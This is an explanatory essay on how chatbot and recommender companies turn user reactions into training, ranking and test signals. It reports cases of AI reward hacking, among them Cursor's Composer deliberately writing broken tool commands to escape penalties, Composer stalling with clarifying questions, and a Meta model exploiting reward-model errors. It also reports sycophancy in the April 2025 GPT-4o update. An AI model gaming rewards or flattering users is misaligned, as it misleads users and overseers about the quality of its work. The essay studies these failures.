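# Users as unwitting providers of reward signals, and what they should be told

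## How user reactions become training and ranking signals

Chatbots, coding assistants and recommendation feeds all learn from their users. When someone presses the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, asks for another answer, accepts a line of suggested code or watches a video to the end, the company can record the action and use it to decide what the product does next. People intend some of these actions as judgments, but they take many others just to get something done.

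A *user signal* is any recorded user action that a company uses to train, select or rank what its system produces. OpenAI's 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* uses the term for thumbs ratings, but it also covers actions such as skipping a song. *Explicit feedback* is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs rating, a star or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is behavior that a company reads as a judgment although the user did not mean it as one. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives clicks, skips and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) as examples. In a conversation, the user's next message can also be implicit feedback. When a programmer restates a requirement in different words, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding assistants, treats this as a rejection of the previous attempt.

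Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. Copying an answer suggests that it was useful. But a satisfied user may not bother to copy, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, so the absence of a copy doesn't reliably indicate a bad answer. Copying also depends on the kind of answer, since people copy code but seldom copy the year of a battle.

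Before a model can learn from user reactions, developers must convert them into a *reward signal*, a number that training pushes the model to increase. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Companies usually use several signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the signals' relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

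People cannot rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human judgments. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. If people consistently preferred the shorter of two recipes, the reward model will tend to score a new short recipe above a new long one.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the whole procedure. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

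1. People rank several possible outputs.
2. The developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model.
4. Training adjusts the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

*Preference data* are records of which output a person preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a model's output before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related kinds of training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Chatbots now give the direct, tidy answers users expect partly because of RLHF.

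A recommender mostly chooses among items that already exist. A *ranking signal* is a user signal it uses to choose which items to show and in what order. For example, someone who finishes three videos about sourdough may then see a fourth at the top of their feed.

### One thumbs-up, four uses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The answer opens with a joke, the user enjoys it, the stain comes out, and the user presses thumbs-up. The company can use that rating in four ways, possibly several at once. Google's August 2026 privacy notice for its Gemini apps lists personalizing the service, measuring its performance and improving the underlying models together as uses for the data it collects.

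A rating can change what the user who gave it sees. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, tells users that their votes on its messages help their own Replika learn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a daily briefing, since retired, that used thumbs ratings on its cards, among other signals, to choose each user's topics. The ratings were therefore a ranking signal for that user alone. Users could also view or delete their feedback history, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*.

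A user's rating can also help train the model that everyone uses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recount in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI early on combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with other labeled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets a similar rule for business customers of its chatbot Claude. The company does not train on their data by default, unless someone sends feedback or otherwise agrees.

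A third possibility is that the user was unknowingly trying out a new version. An *A/B test* gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A thumbs-up in such a test counts in favor of one version, so it can matter even if no model ever trains on it. Lambert notes that some developers train future models directly on the preferences they collect, while others use them only to compare models.

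Finally, a rating can lead staff to review the conversation. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* explains that after a user gives a rating in Gemini Notebook, a research tool, the company collects the related prompts, uploads and outputs, and trained reviewers look for problems in them. This applies to a thumbs-up as well as a thumbs-down, so a reviewer might notice that a stain remover the user liked gives off a toxic gas.

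Written reports can be more useful than ratings alone. In March 2026 a bug caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. At first, staff could not distinguish complaints about this and two other faults from normal variation in feedback, and internal tests did not reproduce the problems. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users made the repairs possible by sending reports through a feedback command or posting specific examples online.

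These differences affect who bears the consequences. Personalization mainly affects the person who pressed the button. If the jokes become tiresome, that person will notice and can vote the other way. Training and A/B tests affect strangers, including people who would have liked the cleaning instructions without the jokes, and ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. The rater is also unlikely to see the effect or be able to undo it. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it. Anthropic and Google both detach feedback from the user's account before using or reviewing it, which protects privacy but presumably makes a rating harder to trace and withdraw.

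In Replika, a thumbs-up teaches the user's own companion. In the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic may use the rated conversation for research, for studying user behavior and for training, but does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Because the icon shows little about these uses, a person who switches between the two products could easily assume the button does the same thing in both.

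### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Developers built much of RLHF around paid raters. According to Lambert, a company buying preference data signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on long instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and receives the data in weekly batches. It often discards a good part of the early batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for the annotators and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne adds that OpenAI used 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off in choosing annotators. Anthropic's researchers supervised less closely in work from 2022, mostly letting crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but those workers still knew that rating was their job.

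Chatbot users have no instructions for giving feedback, and they came for something else. No one has told them whether a thumbs-up should mean that the answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read. People also tend to ask about things they do not know, which makes the replies hard for them to grade. Sharma and colleagues, who interviewed 16 regular chatbot users, list verifiability among four barriers to good feedback. They also cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which under 4 percent contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that training models on the content of users' complaints in real chats helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

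Companies still have good reasons to want this feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, point out that it is cheap to collect, plentiful and tied to real situations, and that it may represent users better than annotators' ratings do. For example, a user who tries advice for removing a wine stain finds out whether it works, while an annotator only compares two written answers. The claim that this feedback represents users better is the weakest of these. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily ChatGPT users were somewhat more likely than others to leave thumbs ratings, so the feedback may overrepresent heavy users.

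Coyne also asks why a developer should defer to a rater, and finds three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Ordinary users cannot extend the designers' judgment very well, since they have not seen what the designers want. They can supply evidence, at least about their own satisfaction. It is much harder to credit them with authority over a system's behavior if they do not know they are exercising any.

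### What users may not know

Some users are unwitting in one sense of the word: they do not know that the company records the action at all. A thumbs button looks as though it sends feedback, but copying a paragraph or lingering over it does not. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements and gaze were more informative about people's preferences than the length of the answers, which is usually one of the strongest cues. Reward models given only the question and the answers predicted those preferences with about 55 percent accuracy. These findings show what such recordings could reveal, but they do not show that chatbot companies track users' eyes.

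Other users know that the company keeps a record but do not realize that the company uses it to train a system. They may think of the record as a chat history or a customer survey that someone will read. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six of the leading developers it examined train on users' chats and often describe the practice ambiguously. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) suggests that many users may be unaware of this or of any chance to opt out, though this is a cautious remark and not a measured result.

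Some users know that their feedback can contribute to AI development. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and among the 152 who had sent written comments, the main motive was to make that contribution. The respondents were early adopters, however, and 41 percent of the whole sample had already used AI or data science tools more than casually. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third did not know that they could.

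Users can also know that their reactions train the model without knowing how the company weighs them, or for whose benefit. In the method that *The Verification Horizon* describes, an automated judge records whether the user approved of the assistant's work and, separately, whether the user was being fair. If a programmer scolds an assistant that followed instructions correctly, the judge records the reaction as negative and unreasonable. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' follow-up messages by how satisfied they seem, but when a message is unclear, its instructions allow the quality of the chatbot's answer to determine the score, which then partly reflects someone else's opinion of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) ranks candidate replies partly by the predicted chance that the user will keep chatting, which may suit the company better than the user. People who write comments seldom learn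 what happened to their comments. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, only 11 percent had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

A notice that a company records clicks would help the first of these groups but do little for the last. So one question is what companies should tell users about their reactions: that they are recorded, that the records are used to train or test a system, how much they count, and who benefits. Another is how knowing this affects the feedback users give. Someone who learns that a thumbs-up on a joke will shape the answers strangers receive may judge more carefully, or may press the button to influence those answers.

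## How products turn behavior into reward

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each partly described how they train their systems on user reactions. Meta's paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, is the most detailed. It covers the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, starting from its Llama 3.1, and released eight after the public launch in July 2024.

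### From a reaction to a prediction

Meta wanted to raise engagement, roughly how many people chat with the characters and how much. The models could not be trained on engagement directly, because training requires an immediate score for each answer and engagement is measured days later, as a total across many users. The researchers therefore trained other models to predict how users would react, and experimented with using the predictions as scores.

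They tried five user signals:

- The user sends another message within ten minutes.
- The user reacts to the latest response with a "love" emoji.
- The user reacts with a thumbs-up emoji.
- The user reacts with a thumbs-down emoji.
- The user writes feedback about the response.

The first is implicit feedback. The emoji reactions count as explicit feedback, but in a chat with a fictional boyfriend, a user could easily mean a heart as a reply to the character rather than a rating of the software.

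For most of these signals the researchers trained a binary classifier, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. It reads the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest response, and estimates the probability *p* that the user will react in the given way. The log supplies the correct answer, *s*, which is 1 if the user did react that way and 0 if not. Training then reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

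loss = −[*s* · log *p* + (1 − *s*) · log(1 − *p*)]

Only one half of the formula applies to any given response. If the user pressed thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier had put the chance of that at 90 percent, and 2.3 if it had put the chance at 10 percent. Over many conversations, the loss is lowest when the predictions match how often people press the button in each situation. A classifier can reach this minimum without learning why they press it. Silence is entered as a zero, whether the user decided against pressing the button or never considered it.

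Beside these classifiers Meta trained preference models on the judgments of trained annotators, who saw two responses to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. The preference model that guides training gives each response a score *r*, and its loss follows a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

loss = −log σ(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected response)

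Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model assigns a 73 percent probability to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

Because both responses belong to the same conversation, subtracting one score from the other cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a romantic topic or a user in a good mood. A thumbs-up classifier scores one response at a time, with no second score to subtract, so the topic and the user's mood can move its prediction as much as the quality of the response does.

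Meta based the reward mainly on annotators' preferences and gave user signals a supporting role, because the signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. But users' conversations, after privacy and safety filtering, also supplied material for annotators to judge and prompts for training the model, so someone who never reacted with an emoji could still help train the next version by chatting. Recent conversations were especially useful. When Meta trained on prompts from the latest model's users instead of prompts from earlier versions, one measure of engagement rose by 10.6 percent.

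### Testing on engagement

Meta tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test, typically giving the new model to 10 percent of traffic and the current one to another 10 percent. It reported two measures of engagement. *Engagement breadth* is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at least once. For example, if the periods are days, and users average 2 active days with the current model and 2.1 with the new one, breadth is 5 percent higher with the new model.

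The definition of depth does not specify whether it counts messages, minutes or something else. Depth also leaves out everyone who stayed away, so a version could raise it by driving off casual users. This makes depth hard to interpret without breadth.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Since Meta assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the new models made people chat more, but much weaker evidence that people were better off. Someone might chat longer because a character is good company or because it keeps misunderstanding them, and a week is too short to find out whether they will regret the time they spent.

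### Why Meta held back from training on clicks

The eighth version, V12, went wrong. Before a release, the researchers calculate a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's response above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50 to 65 percent. The reward model built from ordinary users' conversations gave V12 a win rate of 70.7 percent. The one built from internal test conversations gave it only 43.7 percent, which suggested it was worse than its predecessor. The results with real users matched neither extreme, as breadth hardly changed (+0.05 percent) and depth fell by 2.9 percent. V12 also used far more emojis than most other versions.

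The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores are unreliable for responses unlike those. Enough training against these scores will produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a warning.

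In a small early study, the user-signal classifiers for continuing the chat and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But the researchers found four biases that made user-signal classifiers unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

One problem is delayed feedback. People often give no reaction when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then press thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows. The classifier credits only the answer, so it favors long answers over useful questions. Another problem is what the researchers call ending bias. People tend to press thumbs-up as they are leaving, when they and the chatbot are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the classifier learns to reward pleasantries and flattery, which can lead to sycophancy.

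The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies a great deal between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation alone. The classifiers also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, which is confounding context because a cheerful user may press thumbs-up on a mediocre response. A classifier can have all four biases and still predict reactions accurately, but the biases become a problem when training treats a high chance of a thumbs-up as proof of a good response.

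Meta kept two of the five signals, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, for limited use in rejection sampling. In this method, its system writes several responses to a real user's prompt, ranks them, and adds the best one to the training data if its score is high enough. The classifiers for the two signals contribute extra scores to the ranking. This is safer than reinforcement learning because it only picks among responses that existing models already write. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model toward higher scores, so it has many more chances to exploit a flaw in the score.

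The case against direct training is plausible but partly anecdotal. Meta describes the four biases but does not measure their size. V12 does not isolate the effect of clicks, because annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Correcting the reward may not be enough. In one experiment the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

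### A new model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on users' reactions. Meta decided against doing this. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. It is fairly easy to simulate the computer that runs the code, but much harder to simulate the programmer making the requests, so Cursor uses real programmers.

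Each cycle begins when Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from people's sessions with it. Software converts users' reactions into reward signals, and training adjusts the model to earn more reward. Cursor then runs the new version through coding tests to check for serious faults, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback concerns the model being trained or one very close to it. With older feedback, training might keep correcting behavior the model no longer shows.

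In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest but could add up over many cycles. The first two measures are themselves user signals, so an edit that contains a security hole would count as a success if the programmer kept it and never complained.

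Composer also found two ways to earn reward without doing better work. One involved its use of tools, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool command, so Composer began to write broken commands on purpose in tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

In the other loophole, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

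Meta found nearly the reverse. Its thumbs-up classifier undervalued clarifying questions because users seldom give them a thumbs-up. The way a developer turns user behavior into reward, which users don't see, can thus affect whether a chatbot asks too many questions or too few.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this kind of training than in a simulation. Real users want their work done, so a model that games the reward will annoy them, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is fair for failures that users notice and the system counts. But a programmer whose task failed after a broken command presumably noticed, and Cursor's own software discarded the evidence.

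Cursor expects the feedback to change as Composer takes on longer jobs. Users now usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If Composer works alone for several hours, there will be fewer reactions, but each will be about a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations, where programmers' reactions would mostly shape a tool that they and their colleagues use.

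### Choosing which model answers

User signals can also train the part of a product that decides which model answers a question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a *router* to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals that included users switching models, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness. Someone who switched to the slower model after a poor answer was giving feedback, probably without realizing it.

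The announcement gives no weights for these signals, and a switch between models is hard to interpret. The user may have found the answer wrong, wanted a second opinion, or just been curious about the other model. Preferences were also not the only basis for routing. By October 2025, OpenAI's router was also sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models better suited to them.

OpenAI has since withdrawn much of the automatic switching. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes the company's November 2025 statement that GPT-5.1 would still route each question. In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to the reasoning model, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed to saving money. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, switching became an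 optional setting for paying users in March 2026, and the company retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on September 14, 2026, except for safety purposes. The March and September notes do not cover what happened to the router's training.

User behavior still influences ChatGPT's defaults. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking on its Standard and Light settings because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change also accidentally shortened thinking on the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more of it, and OpenAI did not restore that setting until February 4. Speed is a real benefit, but users can feel a delay immediately and may never discover that a quicker answer was slightly worse, so a company that learns from their reactions will tend to learn more about delays than about small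 losses in quality.

In August 2026 OpenAI also began ranking plugins (add-ons for ChatGPT) by whether people keep using them after installation. Video and music services have long used similar signals to rank content. Continued use is probably more informative than the number of installations, because people install many things that they try only once.

### What reactions can add

User feedback has so many biases that companies might do better to ignore it and let a strong model judge the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether users' complaints contain anything that a model could not work out alone. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and planted errors in them. In one, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted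 every account. They then asked two other models to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated user feedback. They also ran the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
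| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The larger model found most of the problems unaided, and the complaints helped it with many of the rest. The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another strong model which version was better. For the larger model's answers to real complaints, this judge picked the fixed version only 34 percent of the time. It seems to have chosen based on general polish more than on the correction the user had asked for. This might help explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi found little benefit from training on complaints for complex questions, since an automated judge may have missed some of the improvement. But this explanation is a guess, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested rewritten answers and did not train a model on them.

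The results for real complaints are also less certain than the table suggests. The researchers used an automated check to judge whether each problem had gone away, and on these conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check. They also set aside about half of the complaints as matters of personal taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, acting on the complaint helps that person but may not suit the next user.

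A user's reaction can reflect only what the user knows. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. In one test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had completed the task. A separate model classified their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. In a shopping test, where the simulated user did know the result, an earlier version of the classifying model misclassified polite ways of giving up as success, and three of five models collapsed. The users were artificial, so we shouldn't expect the 80 percent figure to carry over to real products. But real people also give thanks before they know the result, for example when they thank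 a travel agent for a booking before they reach the hotel.

Less deliberate behavior may add information too. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (June 2026), 59 paid workers consented to have a website record their mouse position and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second while they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. With these recordings, reward models predicted the workers' preferences with 64 percent accuracy, up from 55 percent with the text alone. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight language models, and the improvement in the models' answers nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.35 on the study's quality measure.

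Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer. This raises a privacy concern because any website can record mouse movements without asking for camera access. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. The study covered 1,336 questions, 695 of which involved a choice between two answers, and 27 people did 80 percent of the tasks. The researchers also used all of the data to choose the 50 most useful measurements before testing how well they predicted preferences, which can make the predictions look more accurate than they would be for new users.

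### What silence hides

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1 to 3 percent of users give explicit feedback, such as ratings, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. Feedback within the conversation skews negative. In a collection of 88,920 real chats, a model labeled about 12 percent as containing dissatisfaction and only 5 percent as containing satisfaction. Unhappy users have more reason to write again than users who already have what they need.

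Wang and colleagues used this imbalance. When a user had complained about an answer, they showed the model the complaint, had it write a new answer, and trained it to prefer the new one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of real user questions from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that built on answers users had liked lowered the score to 37.9. This suggests that complaints may be better training material than praise, though the methods also differed in other ways.

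Copying, liking and sharing produce no complaints at all, only actions and missing actions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (March 2026) describes the problem with a short formula:

recorded feedback = preference × action

Each term is 1 or 0. Preference is 1 if the user is satisfied, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to respond in the recorded way, here by copying. The log contains a copy only when both are 1:

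| | Inclined to copy | Not inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copy recorded | Nothing recorded |
| Dissatisfied | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded |

The log therefore contains no definite negatives, because three different situations look identical in it. It also has *selection bias*, because people copy some kinds of answer more readily than others, so the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones.

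The proposed remedy is to estimate two things for each answer: the chance that the user is satisfied and the chance that the user is inclined to copy. Together, these give the chance that a user who copied nothing was still satisfied. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with an answer. In a casual chat, where only 20 percent are inclined to copy, a user who copied nothing still has a 55 percent chance of having been satisfied. For a factual answer that 90 percent are inclined to copy, the chance drops to 13 percent. Training can then treat not copying as weak evidence of dissatisfaction in the casual chat and strong evidence for the factual answer.

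The method corrects the bias fully only if both estimates are right, which the log alone cannot guarantee. If users copy an answer 12 percent of the time, 60 percent may be satisfied and 20 percent of those inclined to copy, or 20 percent may be satisfied and 60 percent of those inclined to copy. Telling these apart takes further assumptions or another source of information. The tests also used simulated data, made from datasets of explicit ratings in which some ratings were hidden according to chosen rules, so they don't show how well the method works when real people copy things for less orderly reasons.

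An invented example shows how the same bias affects thumbs ratings. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 plain answers and 1,000 flattering ones, and that the two kinds satisfy users equally well:

| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900 | 900 |
| Thumbs up | 10 | 40 |
| Thumbs down | 5 | 5 |
| Positive share of ratings | 67% | 89% |
| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 1.1% | 4.4% |

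Both columns have 900 satisfied users, but the company sees only the ratings, which are 89 percent positive for the flattering answers and 67 percent positive for the others. The whole gap comes from the last row, where a compliment makes a satisfied user four times as likely to press the button.

A classifier like Meta's would correctly predict a 1 percent chance of a thumbs-up for a plain answer and a 4 percent chance for a flattering one. More data would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. The company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, including those who had pressed nothing, whether they were satisfied, although some would ignore that question too. If it trained on the thumbs ratings instead, the chatbot would become more flattering without making users more satisfied.

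## What models learn from user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a more flattering version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Users have a stake in knowing how companies use their reactions, because those reactions can change the answers they get, including answers about their health, work and relationships.

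*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' own interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot praises business plans whether or not they are good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, combined several changes, including a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

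An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this without anyone touching the main one. Suppose the reward is a weighted average, and a chatbot could give either a frank answer or a flattering one:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Reward, main signal only | Reward, 20% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

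The main signal slightly favors the frank answer, while the thumbs signal strongly favors the flattering one. If thumbs ratings get more than about 14 percent of the weight, training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights it gave these signals.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. But the A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which measure the same approval that training had just rewarded.

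OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, partly from user feedback. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

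In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a longer post on May 2, it added that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI explained in neither post how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to record than a click. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can press thumbs-up within seconds but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI has also continued to adjust ChatGPT to what users seem to prefer, such as faster responses.

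The evidence that thumbs ratings caused the problem is limited. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It did acknowledge that it had not disclosed enough about the update. It had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about them. People who noticed the flattery that weekend could not have known that other users' ratings might be part of the reason.

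### How people rate advice that takes their side

OpenAI's experience suggests that people reward flattery, but experiments can test this directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to take their side or to challenge them.

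Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side in the dispute felt 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. These two effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

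No participant saw both kinds of reply. Chatbot users usually do not either, so they rate an answer without knowing what a franker one would have said. A 9 percent difference in ratings is small for any one person, but if it holds across many people, training can push a model steadily toward flattery.

The comparison probably overstates how much people like flattery itself. The alternative was a reply that disapproved of them, so some of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions immediately afterward, using survey scales, which people may fill in more carefully than they press a thumbs button.

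A study of 11 ordinary chatbots found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

### What Claude's users approved of

Thumbs ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern, though they are harder to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for what they call *disempowerment potential*, the risk that an exchange will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They looked for three kinds:

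- *Reality distortion*, in which the chatbot could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government plot is targeting them.
- *Value judgment distortion*, in which someone leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*, in which someone hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

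A small model first discarded conversations where the question was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is loose for a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the analysis of thumbs ratings depends on distinguishing them.

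Anthropic reports that, of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships than about software.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and compared it with the share for all rated conversations, which served as the baseline:

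| Thumbs-up share compared with the baseline | Reality | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Signs that the distortion had happened | Higher | Lower | Lower |

People tended to approve of conversations that put their judgment at risk. Approval fell when they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example when they sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. This reversal is partly a product of the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. The result for reality distortion is more troubling, because people who had adopted a false belief generally kept approving of the conversation, so their ratings did not show that anything was wrong.

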